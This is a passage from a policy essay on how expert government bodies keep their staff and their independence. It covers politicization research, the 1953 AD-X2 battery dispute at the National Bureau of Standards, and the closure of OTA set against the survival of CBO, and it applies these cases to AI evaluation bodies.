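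The arrangement fails if jobs are too insecure, expertise is too hard to acquire, or outside pay is far higher. It also fails if the experts' views are so far from the legislature's that it refuses them any discretion, as the ally principle predicts. More surprisingly, it fails if nearly every official is a zealot, because each can take a better-paid outside job and trust a successor to do the work.

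Gailmard and Patty limited their argument to expertise that loses at least some of its value outside the job, but an AI evaluator who learns to break a language model's safeguards can sell that skill to an AI company. She therefore has a reason to learn it without any promise of tenure. Her knowledge of classified threats, or of the faults in last year's tests, is harder to sell. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the rules needed to keep committed experts depend heavily on whether the private sector values what they have learned. Job security may matter less, and pay more, to an AI tester than they did to a budget examiner.

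The model also leaves out scientists who mainly want to be right and to have their colleagues know it, though scientific agencies employ many of them. These scientists care about their work but may have no strong wish about what the government does with it. Control over methods and the freedom to publish could take the place of influence over policy for them. If so, an evaluation body can give its staff a reason to stay without giving them a say in whether ministers ban an AI model.

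### Who leaves, and who stops learning

Surveys of American officials broadly support the model. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis used a large survey of federal executives from 2007 and 2008 and found that executives were more likely to intend to leave when senior career staff had little influence over policy, and less likely when they had expertise specific to their agency. Actual departures show a related pattern. John de Figueiredo, an economist at Duke University, told WRVO (2016) that unusually many senior career officials leave in the year after a presidential election, and that even more leave when their agency's mission is at odds with the new administration.

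In *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (2017), the political scientist Mark Richardson defined politicization as the concentration of policy influence among appointees, and found that it raised turnover and reduced investment in expertise. In a journal article based on an original survey of federal executives, he found that civil servants who disagreed with their agency's appointees were more likely to see the agency as politicized. Those who saw it that way were in turn more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build expertise.

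The survey evidence has an obvious weakness. Disliking their bosses' policies may by itself lead people to call the agency politicized and to lose interest in the job. In that case, having fewer appointees would not help much. The finding about learning still matters for an evaluation body, because a count of resignations would not include staff who stay but stop keeping up with the field.

Departures have been much larger since Donald Trump returned to office. The Partnership for Public Service calculated that the number of career officials in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, had fallen by nearly 30% since December 2024. The US Geological Survey had lost 70.6% of its own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose work is among the closest in government to AI security testing, had lost more than half, according to the Partnership's *Mission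 at risk*. These figures don't measure how well the remaining staff work, and layoffs and reorganisations coincided with the growth in appointees. Researchers will find it harder to separate the causes because the government cancelled its annual employee survey, which the Partnership said had measured performance across four administrations.

### Programmes under appointees and career officials

To test whether agencies do worse work under political control, which surveys of staff can't show, David Lewis used grades from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). George W. Bush's administration scored federal programmes from 0 to 100 with this tool. Examiners at OMB and officials from the agency answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. The programme's results made up half of its score, and its design, planning and management made up the rest.

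Lewis compared 614 programmes by who ran the responsible bureau. Programmes under career managers averaged 70 points, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees averaged 64. Some of that difference could have come from appointees running larger or more difficult programmes, so he adjusted for the type of programme, its budget, the kind of agency and the politics when it was created. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. The gap is modest, about enough to move a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

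He then looked for the reason. Appointees had somewhat more education and much more experience of managing in the private sector, but neither was associated with better scores. Programmes scored 4 to 6 points higher if their chief had worked in the bureau before running it. Scores rose by another 2 to 2.5 points for each extra ten months the chief had been in charge, levelling off after seven years or more. Career managers had more prior experience in the bureau and stayed in charge longer. Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, which suggests that some insulation from the president helps, though few chiefs had such terms.

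Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programmes and separated appointees by background. Programmes averaged 73 under career managers, 69 under most appointees and 55 under appointees who had worked on the president's campaign. After adjustments like those in the earlier work, programmes run by appointees in general scored about 5 to 7 points below those run by career managers. Programmes run by appointees from the campaign or the national party scored another 9 to 13 points lower.

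These results come from very few people. Only eight managers had campaign work in their official biographies, and they ran 57 programmes. When Gallo and Lewis allowed for differences between departments, the additional gap for people from the campaign or party shrank to between 4 and 6 points and was barely distinguishable from chance. In their supplementary results, neither gap was statistically significant in conservative agencies after a full set of adjustments.

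### How far to trust the scores

The studies of political control rely on scores from OMB, which reported to the president whose appointees it was grading. Liberal agencies such as the Department of Education scored lower than conservative ones such as the Department of Defense, and nobody can say for certain whether the liberal agencies were worse run or the examiners were biased. Gallo and Lewis hoped that scores under a Democratic president would settle the question, but the Obama administration dropped the scoring system.

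Career officials who had taken part in the grading also doubted it. In a survey, only 44% said the scores at least sometimes reflected real differences between programmes in their agency. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated the analysis using only agencies where most career officials thought the scores were meaningful, and the gaps remained.

The result is more convincing because any bias would probably have pushed it the other way. If the Bush administration had wanted to favour one group of managers, it would presumably have favoured the ones it had chosen, but it gave them lower grades. A pass from a tester who was reluctant to give one is convincing for the same reason.

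Selection is a harder problem, because presidents don't assign appointees to programmes at random. They may send trusted people to fix the worst ones, in which case poor performance would attract appointees rather than result from them. They may also want some programmes to fail. Lewis tested for this by leaving out programmes created when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, which a Republican appointee would have most reason to neglect. The performance gap grew, when it should have shrunk if deliberate neglect explained it. Statistical checks for selection didn't overturn the results either, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences between programmes.

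Donald Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* describes similar findings from studies of police departments, which reduced violent crime after they adopted merit systems, and the US postal service, which improved after civil service rules arrived in the 1880s. These studies compare performance before and after reform, so they don't depend on OMB's grades. But they concern hiring by merit instead of patronage, and the spoils system was far more extreme than having a few appointees at the top of an agency.

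PART never measured candour, which is the studies' most important limit for an evaluation body. A programme's score doesn't show whether it slanted its public reports to please the White House. The studies give good reason to think that appointees, especially campaign staff, make agencies somewhat less competent on average, but they offer little evidence about whether outsiders believe what those agencies publish.

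### What appointees bring

The case for appointees rests on energy, access and priority. Lewis's *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* accepted that they can overcome inertia and bring new information to an office whose staff are used to hearing only one another. His statistics offer some support. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on the part of the grade that measured whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sensible design. They were better at turning political wishes into workable plans, but not at delivering results.

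An evaluation body could benefit from that skill. A former aide to the minister can tell the testers early which decision is coming. She can also get her calls returned when the body needs access to a model or more computing power.

An agency's priority to the president may matter even more. Bednar and Lewis (2023), in *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, argued that presidents neglect most agencies because voters reward new policies and rarely notice good management. They measured how quickly four presidents, from Bush to Biden, nominated people to vacant posts, and drew on a 2020 survey of federal executives. Nominations came sooner in agencies that carried out the president's priorities. Executives also reported more investment in their agency's capacity when it was a priority or shared the president's views. Even a fully independent testing office may lack the resources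 to run tests if no one in the White House cares about it.

Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on U.S. Federal Agency Performance*, found that leaving Senate-confirmed political posts empty had meaningful consequences for how well agencies performed. An agency designed to have a political head seems to suffer when it lacks one. This is compatible with career managers doing better than political appointees in the jobs below.

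The quality of appointees also varies with the president's interest in the agency. *Presidents and Patronage* (Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis, 2014), a study of 1,307 Obama appointees, found that presidents who give out jobs for non-policy reasons favour agencies that are not on their agenda. The low scores of campaign staff may therefore be a poor guide to how an AI body would perform if the president considered it vital. Such a body is more likely to get a capable appointee with firm instructions, and its scientists would have more reason to fear political interference than an incompetent leader.

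Even a good appointee can leave problems behind. In 2004, Bush sent Porter Goss to run the Central Intelligence Agency with a team of aides from Congress, and about 20 top career managers left. Senator John McCain thought the agency was "dysfunctional" and backed whatever Goss had to do to reform it, while opponents of the administration feared for national security. Lewis pointed out that a very able appointee can improve an agency while he stays, but few agencies get several in a row. Meanwhile, career staff see the best jobs go to outsiders and look for work elsewhere.

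Some evidence suggests that a mix of political control and career protection works best. George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas studied forecasts of state tax revenue, which resemble AI evaluations in that experts produce a finding that politicians may want to influence. In Lewis's summary, the most accurate forecasts came from offices that combined an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff whom managers could dismiss at will. Offices that were political or protected at both levels did worse. At the federal level, OMB was more optimistic than the less politicized Social Security Administration in some of its longer-range forecasts, but its optimism didn't appear to vary with the degree of politicization. Forecasters also face a check that AI testers mostly don't, because anyone can compare a forecast with the state's actual revenue at the end of the year.

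## The 1953 battery additive dispute at the National Bureau of Standards

In 1953, Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, a laboratory in his department, after its scientists found that a popular battery additive did nothing useful. It mattered that anyone who doubted the finding could buy some batteries and repeat the test. Five months later, Weeks reinstated the director permanently. The Bureau later became NIST, which now houses the US centre. The centre lost its own director in 2026.

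### A powder the Bureau would not name

The additive, Battery AD-X2, was a powder for lead-acid car batteries. As these batteries discharge, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on their plates, and charging turns them back into useful material. If a battery stands uncharged for too long, the crystals grow and harden, and the battery gives little current and is difficult to charge. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator from Oakland, California, sold AD-X2 as a remedy. He had many satisfied customers, and a respected chemist, Merle Randall, was his consultant.

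The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. AD-X2 consisted almost entirely of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, and the Bureau had dismissed additives of this kind in a 1931 leaflet. By policy, it tested branded products only when another government agency asked, and it didn't publish their names. So Ritchie could tell customers that the leaflet didn't apply to AD-X2, because the Bureau had never tested it.

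NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, describes how the Bureau handled this awkward position. George Vinal, who ran its battery research, tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949 and told nobody outside the Bureau. In 1950 the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against misleading advertising, report the negative results and name the product. The group distributed 50,000 copies of the report. The chapter's account of this episode contradicts its conclusion that the Bureau followed its policy throughout the affair.

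Ritchie took his complaint to Congress. His distributors wrote to their senators, and by the end of 1951, 28 senators and one congressman had written to the Bureau.

### The test of June 1952

Allen Astin, a physicist who had become acting director the previous autumn, hoped to settle the argument with a test that followed Ritchie's procedure. Astin supervised the test personally, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), staff obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries that had been in storage for about four years, Ritchie approved 16 of them, and a repair shop rewired these as 32 smaller batteries.

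Staff added AD-X2 to half of the 32 batteries. They charged and discharged the other half in the same way without the powder, as controls. The controls were essential because slow charging can revive an old battery without any additive. Astin later told the Senate that if he had treated all 32, he would have had the same experience as most of Ritchie's supporters.

The batteries to be treated were chosen using a table of random numbers. Astin added the powder with one helper from outside the battery laboratory, and only he knew which batteries had received it. The staff who took the measurements therefore couldn't favour either group, even unconsciously. They also took no readings before charging began, in case a later change revealed which batteries contained the powder.

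After four days of charging, staff set ten batteries aside and discharged the other 22. The treated batteries delivered 208 watt hours on average and the untreated ones 206, a gap that chance could easily explain. At 300 amperes, about the current needed to start an engine, the untreated batteries delivered slightly more, 132.5 watt hours against 126, and the difference was statistically significant. Staff then took the remaining ten batteries apart. Nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates without knowing which batteries had been treated, and found no reliable difference.

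Ritchie rejected the result. His procedure had called for replacing some of the acid with water whenever its density passed a certain limit. But AD-X2 made the acid denser, so under that rule staff might have diluted only the treated batteries and spoiled the comparison. Astin believed that Ritchie had agreed to a higher limit and equal treatment for all batteries, but nobody had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change to his procedure "ruinous" and listed nine others.

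A signed procedure would have removed that objection, though he might have found another. In 1951 the Bureau had complained to a senator that promoters of additives recommended a different test each time the Bureau refuted the last one. The Bureau was trying to prove that additives didn't work, and someone could always propose another test, no matter how many had found no benefit.

### Why MIT's results looked different

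The Senate Select Committee on Small Business asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for independent tests. In December 1952, Harold Weber, a chemical engineer there, reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells. The committee published a summary with comments by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie. Laidler wrote that the tests gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer."

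MIT had drawn no such conclusion. James Beattie, a chemist on Weber's team, had written that he couldn't say whether the effects would benefit a battery in normal use. The committee left his comment out of its press release.

Weber had shown that AD-X2 could change how a battery behaved, but the Bureau wanted to know whether it made a battery work better. According to Physics Today's *The Astin Case*, the Bureau explained that most of MIT's tests drew only 5 to 10 amperes, whereas starting an engine takes 200 to 300. MIT had also used acid so dilute that it is found only in nearly flat batteries. When the Bureau repeated the work, it confirmed that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles as they charged, but found that an ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect.

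Test conditions didn't fully explain the disagreement, since the Bureau said that at least five of Weber's eight findings conflicted with its own. The Bureau had declined an invitation to take part in the MIT tests because it thought Ritchie's supporters would more readily accept an unfavorable result from MIT alone. That was probably a mistake, because the two laboratories might have agreed in advance on which conditions mattered if they had worked together. Weber told the Senate in June 1953 that his experiments couldn't show whether AD-X2 was commercially useful.

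### The case Weeks made

Weeks, a banker and manufacturer, took office with President Eisenhower in January 1953. In February the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Weeks had this suspended within days. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a pen company, stopped the Bureau from giving the public information about additives and on 24 March asked Astin to resign. The director served at the president's pleasure, so Weeks had the power to do this, but no administration had used that power before.

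A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not "sufficiently objective" because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place."

He had a stronger case on procedure than on science. Two agencies had acted against a small company relying largely on one laboratory, which the Post Office called its "Supreme Court" on such questions. Ritchie's quarterly sales had fallen from $75,000 to $40,000 during 1951, after the Bureau published a fuller report on additives. The Bureau's staff had also discussed their planned publications with the National Better Business Bureau, which had condemned additives for years. An elected government could reasonably object to all this without disputing the Bureau's measurements.

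Customers' approval of AD-X2 was much weaker evidence, because the powder came with sensible instructions, such as cleaning the battery posts and charging slowly, and customers who followed them might have revived their batteries without it. Edward Thye, the committee's chairman, kept asking Astin how so many experienced businessmen could be wrong. Astin answered that a fleet owner would have useful evidence if he treated half his batteries and compared them with the rest.

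Martin (2025), a historian of science, found that this reasoning convinced scientists outside the Bureau but not the sceptical senators judging its conduct. The senators thought a product should be tested in daily use, and they distrusted unfamiliar statistics.

### Why Astin returned

On 3 April, staff arriving at the Bureau found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card "in memory of" Astin, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. Drew Pearson's column had already carried the story in some 300 newspapers, and hostile editorials followed. The American Physical Society warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists into government.

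As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. Weeks could not easily ignore them, because defence work made up 85% of the Bureau's programme. The head of its weapons work warned that its staff had generous offers from industry, and that losing them would set back the country's guided missile programme.

Weeks also needed scientists to carry out the outside reviews he had promised. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organise a review of the battery work unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin was due to leave. In August he made the reinstatement permanent, after the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a legally required panel of outside scientists, unanimously recommended it.

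Astin got his job back before the Academy's battery committee confirmed his staff's findings in its report of 30 October. Martin therefore described the outcome as a political and institutional victory. Press coverage made the dismissal embarrassing, but the threatened resignations and Bronk's refusal probably mattered more, because they put missile work and the promised reviews at risk. It also helped that Astin followed orders and showed no bitterness. Even Thye said he would like Astin as a friend.

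### What the reviews settled

The Academy's committee included chemists, engineers and statisticians. It examined the Bureau's tests and public statements as well as the evidence for Ritchie's claims. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the committee called the tests "excellent" and found the data "adequate to support" the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit". The committee advised the Bureau not to test the product further.

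Ritchie's supporters had some reason to question the committee's independence, because Bronk had pressed for Astin to stay and much of the scientific profession had taken Astin's side. But Weeks had asked for the review himself, and a critic who suspected favouritism could still repeat the tests.

At the committee's request, the Bureau also tested AD-X2 in everyday service. It chose six batteries at random from its own power supply and treated three. After ten and a half years, the treated batteries had on average only 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six batteries are too few to prove that AD-X2 does harm, but the test did not show the benefit that the senators had hoped daily use would reveal.

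A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the Bureau as a whole. It recommended that the Commerce Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the Bureau could keep to scientific questions. This gave the Secretary a recognised role in commercial policy but no say over findings.

The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. It could do so easily because its tests for regulators had taken only about 0.05% of its budget. An AI evaluation body could not do the same, because testing commercial products is most of its work.

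The Kelly committee also thought weapons work had grown too large. The National Bureau of Standards' *Biennial Report 1953 and 1954* records that this work moved to the Defense Department with about 40% of the Bureau's staff. The Bureau gained ten outside advisory committees, most of them nominated by scientific and engineering societies.

Astin remained director until 1969, and Weeks became a strong supporter of the Bureau. Sheaffer lost his authority over the Bureau and resigned in September 1953. Although the Bureau had won the scientific argument, its report stayed in an attic. Weeks had withdrawn the Bureau's publications on additives, and NIST's historian found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban.

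AD-X2 stayed on sale. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, saying it couldn't prove Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint in 1956, after a hearing examiner decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. Ritchie then advertised the product as government approved, and in 1960 the Commission ordered him to stop.

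### Could AI testers defend themselves in the same way?

Astin could defend his staff's neutrality because they had asked a narrow question, used a test that others could repeat, and worked in a field where an outside scientific body could check their work. AI testers can meet the first condition if they choose their questions carefully. They can ask whether a particular attack takes control of a particular model, which is about as narrow as asking whether a powder improves a car battery. The question of whether a model is safe is far broader, and two honest teams could answer it differently because they had different dangers in mind.

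Even a narrow AI test can require testers to prove a negative. If they report that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, a critic can say that better instructions would have brought out the ability. Ritchie made the same kind of objection, and he was wrong. A critic of an AI test is more likely to be right, because the Bureau had three decades of experience with additives, while methods for testing AI models are still new.

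Repeating a test is fairly easy for an open-weight model if the testers publish their code and the critic has enough computing power. For other models, the critic needs the developer's permission, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. Testers can follow Astin's precautions by giving two models the same tasks under the same conditions and hiding from human graders which model wrote each answer. They also need to justify those conditions, as the dispute with MIT showed. A model may do much better with more time or better software tools, just as AD-X2 looked more interesting at 5 amperes than at 300.

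Outside review is the hardest condition to meet. The Academy's committee could examine all the Bureau's data and publish its verdict because the battery powder raised no national security concerns. Reviewers of an AI test may need clearance to see a working attack or information about weapons, and may be unable to explain publicly why they agree with the result. Many of the people best qualified to review the test work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Speed also matters, because a frontier model could have a successor within the roughly six months the Academy took to review a product that hardly changed.

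An evaluation body would therefore do better to appoint its reviewers before a dispute begins, give them access to restricted results, and guarantee their right to publish a verdict even when they must withhold the evidence. Astin already had part of this when Weeks took office, because the Visiting Committee was legally required to report on the Bureau's scientific work.

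## Two expert offices of the US Congress, one closed and one kept

Allen Astin answered to one Cabinet secretary, but experts who work for Congress answer to 535 voting members, some of whom will dislike almost any finding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. It created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to estimate what bills would cost, and that office still operates. Both had a reputation for neutrality by the 1990s, so comparing them helps show how much such a reputation improves an office's chances of survival.

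Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because most of the experts worked for the president. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

### How OTA worked

A board of twelve legislators governed OTA, with three from each party in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director to a six-year term and could end it early. Neither party could give the office orders without votes from the other.

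A committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, and so could the director after consulting the board. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, most requests came from a chair and a senior minority member together, and staff checked that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. Members formally chose the questions, but staff also helped shape them. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical review for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described staff suggesting studies that committees then "requested".

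For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, including scientists, engineers and people from industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. Its own staff remained responsible for the conclusions. Up to 100 outside reviewers might read a draft before the board authorised its release. These reviews helped staff find mistakes and probably also made the finished report harder to attack, because likely critics had already commented on the drafts.

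OTA's reports set out several policies with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to Congress. John Andelin, an assistant director, called this "laying out intellectual road maps" (Reppert 1988, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*). George Brown, a Democrat on OTA's board, thought presenting every point of view was both a strength and a weakness. He wanted OTA to be able to say which option was best.

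### Neutrality as a strategy

OTA did not start out with a neutral reputation. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, was the first chairman of its board, and some conservatives saw the office as his private brain trust. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Kennedy dominated it. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. Legislators also complained that the first director produced too many short analyses and that the second neglected committees in favour of long-range studies.

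John Gibbons, a physicist who became director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1979, worked to keep it out of controversy. By 1991, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks with different political leanings, had jointly described it as "highly credible" to members of both parties. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributed this reputation largely to the fact that OTA avoided taking firm positions on policy.

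The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered an explanation of the change in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, which used OTA to test a theory that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. An expert with a single principal has a reason to favor that principal, because nobody else can reward or punish the expert. In Congress, power is divided among chambers, parties and committees, and it changes hands. A report slanted to please Kennedy would offend people like Holt, who might control OTA's money after the next election. An even-handed report gives every faction something it can use. On this account, OTA adopted neutrality as a strategy for serving many principals at once.

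OTA employed technical experts throughout, but its reputation changed considerably between 1977 and 1988. Bimber's theory fits this change better than the rival explanation that scientists are neutral by training. It also fits the history of OMB, which had one dominant principal and became less neutral.

However, OTA's principals were never equally powerful. Democrats controlled the House from the time OTA began work until 1995, so the office had less to fear from House Republicans than from Democratic committee chairs. Strategic neutrality would probably be weakest towards whoever seems least likely to win power.

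### The missile defence paper

An agency that stays neutral to protect itself might be expected to abandon neutrality when a candid finding would put it at risk. OTA faced that situation in 1984. A year earlier, President Reagan had called for research into a defence that would eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, an MIT researcher and future defence secretary, to study whether space weapons could provide one.

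Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, focused on shooting down missiles while their engines were still burning, when they are hot and easy to disrupt. Existing designs burned for three to five minutes, but studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile carrying a quarter less payload could finish burning in under a minute, leaving the defence little time. The Soviet Union could also use bombers and cruise missiles. Because a few warheads can destroy a city, a shield for the population had to be almost perfect. Carter judged the prospect of such a shield "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should rely on it.

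He was more cautious about a partial defence. He listed possible benefits, such as protecting American missile silos, and side effects, such as the end of the treaty limiting missile defences, and left the choice open. This followed OTA's usual practice, whereas on the perfect shield he went beyond a technical forecast and told policymakers what to conclude from it.

According to Warner, the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked OTA in June to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent it to three outside experts along with the Pentagon's criticisms. All three advised him to keep it, and he did. Warner objected that none of them sympathised with missile defence and that one had publicly opposed Reagan's programme. Another, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, was among the people Carter had thanked in the paper. The National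 Academy of Sciences' endorsement of Astin had been more convincing because the secretary who wanted him out had asked for the review, whereas Gibbons chose his own reviewers.

Critics could also fault OTA's procedures. The board had not approved the paper, because it counted as a "background paper" and not a full assessment, but many readers took it for OTA's official verdict. The paper had cost $29,700, just $300 less than the director could spend without the board's consent. OTA sent copies to board members one day before Senator Larry Pressler, a Republican who had joined a Democratic colleague in asking for its publication, gave it to the press.

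The later work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did not reassure its critics. The advisory panel for its full assessment included Carter, as well as an executive from AT&T Bell Laboratories and a director at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Warner counted about four opponents of the programme on the panel for each sympathiser. In April 1988, after a further study of almost two years, OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. Senator Jesse Helms accused the office that year of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Peter Sharfman, who had overseen Carter's paper, told Reppert that the paper's main findings had become conventional wisdom, even inside the missile defence programme.

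The Pentagon could ask OTA to withdraw a report, but it could not dismiss Gibbons or cut his budget. Congress could do both, but it kept increasing the budget, from $15.6 million in 1985 to $21.3 million in 1995. An expert office can survive angering one branch of government if another funds it. The risk for OTA was losing its supporters in Congress. A month before Carter's paper appeared, Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on OTA's board, warned that work on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA.

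### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own offices. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) then employed about 190 people, including temporary staff. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, called its closure "legislative rightsizing". He argued that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency), the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the same work. He also thought OTA had strayed beyond science, but he told the House that it had "done a good job".

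Kunkle (1995), in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, traced the complaint about duplication to the debates before OTA existed. Heritage, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Fact Sheet*, gave a franker reason for closing OTA. It accepted that OTA did "good work and useful work", but argued that closing the office would make other parts of government "far easier" to eliminate.

Several replies came from Packard's fellow Republicans. Amo Houghton warned that Congress was cutting off "unbiased knowledge about science and technology", according to Common Dreams' *Time for OTA* (2010). He proposed moving most of OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde supported him, pointing out that this would keep the function while cutting 50 jobs and about a third of the budget. The House voted for a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the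 two offices worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. The transfer didn't become law.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered the charge of duplication by saying that the audit agency employed accountants, that the research service was busy with members' enquiries, and that both faced budget cuts of their own. The American Physical Society's *APS President's Letter Regarding the OTA* (1995) urged Packard, on behalf of 42,000 physicists, to keep the office. But OTA's supporters, unlike Astin's supporters in 1953, had no essential work they could withhold.

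Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to wind up its affairs but never repealed the law that created it. OTA therefore still existed in statute in 2019 (Graves and Schuman, 2019, *Fact Sheet*). The House voted that year to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. A founding law evidently offers an expert office little protection without funding.

### How CBO is chosen, used and attacked

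The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate, a senior member of the majority party, appoint CBO's director after hearing from both chambers' Budget Committees. Under the U.S. Code (2024), they must choose on fitness alone, without regard to party. The committees informally take turns recommending a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. The term lasts four years and ends in January of the year before a presidential election.

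The current director, Phillip Swagel, has had support from both parties. A Republican Speaker and a Democratic President pro tempore jointly gave him a second term, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023). The committee's senior Democrat called him a "trusted steward" in the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Boyle Congratulates Dr. Phillip Swagel on Reappointment as Director* (2023).

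Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate. Congress also sets spending limits for its committees. Suppose a Senate committee has $10 billion for new programmes and CBO prices its bill at $12 billion. Any senator can object that the bill breaks the limit, and its supporters then need 60 of the 100 votes to proceed. If the estimate is $9 billion, they don't face that objection. Leaders who dislike a CBO estimate still need another to replace it. The Budget Committees may depart from CBO's figures, but they then have to defend their own.

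Both parties have attacked the office. In February 1994, CBO estimated that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its early years, although the White House had promised savings. Democrats controlled both chambers and many were angry, but they left CBO in place.

On 15 January 2026 Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, introduced the House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), a resolution to dismiss Swagel immediately. Either chamber can remove a director by resolution, as The Lobby News' *H.Res. 1006 · 119th Congress · House* (2026) explains, so a House majority would have been enough. The House sent the resolution to the Budget Committee, which had not acted on it by April. The Congressional Record's *Congressional Budget Office* entry for 2026 also lists a bill to rename CBO the "China Budget Office", as well as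 the estimates that CBO continued to supply in February and March, including one for a bill about the wounding of official working animals.

One member's resolution is a weak threat, but CBO had passed a harder test in 1995, when the Congress that closed OTA kept it. The director's term expired that January, just as Republicans took control, so they could change CBO's leadership without closing the office. They appointed an economist of their choice, June O'Neill. Later that year, in the budget dispute that shut down much of the government, they insisted that Clinton's plan to balance the budget use CBO's figures rather than OMB's. CBO could also be accused of duplication, since OMB already produced budget forecasts, but Republicans in Congress wanted a second set of figures because the first came from the president.

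### Why one lasted and the other did not

Cost does little to explain why Congress closed OTA and kept CBO, since their budgets were about the same size. The saving was mainly symbolic, and Republicans who wanted a symbolic cut had reason to choose an office they could do without.

Slowness was probably the most common complaint about OTA. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. A full assessment took one to two years, while CBO has to produce most estimates before a vote. But OTA gave briefings and testimony while its assessments were under way, and the alternatives Packard proposed were not obviously quicker. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that universities rarely produce such work when Congress needs it. OTA's slowness probably lost it defenders, but it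 can't have been the main reason to hand the work to an academy.

OTA's record on neutrality was good enough that its leading opponents praised its work even while closing it. Some Republicans thought it was biased, and memories of the missile defence dispute lasted for decades. Gibbons's departure in 1993 to become Clinton's science adviser probably added to their suspicion. Members also accused CBO of bias, but Congress kept it. OTA's reputation for neutrality was not enough to keep it open. CBO had a similar reputation, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it would have survived without one.

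The best explanation is that Congress needed CBO's work to pass bills. A committee with a spending bill needed a cost estimate, but a committee could write a law on genetic testing without waiting for OTA. OTA's neutrality gave members few reasons to attack it, but they rarely needed its reports. Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, wrote that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of its sister agencies. Vary Coates, in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, defended OTA but conceded that its reports only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress.

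An expert office can also last by being widely used. The Congressional Research Service has no required role in passing bills, but it answers questions from members of both parties every day, so almost every office in Congress would notice its absence. By contrast, the formal reports of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) went mainly to the committees that had asked for them.

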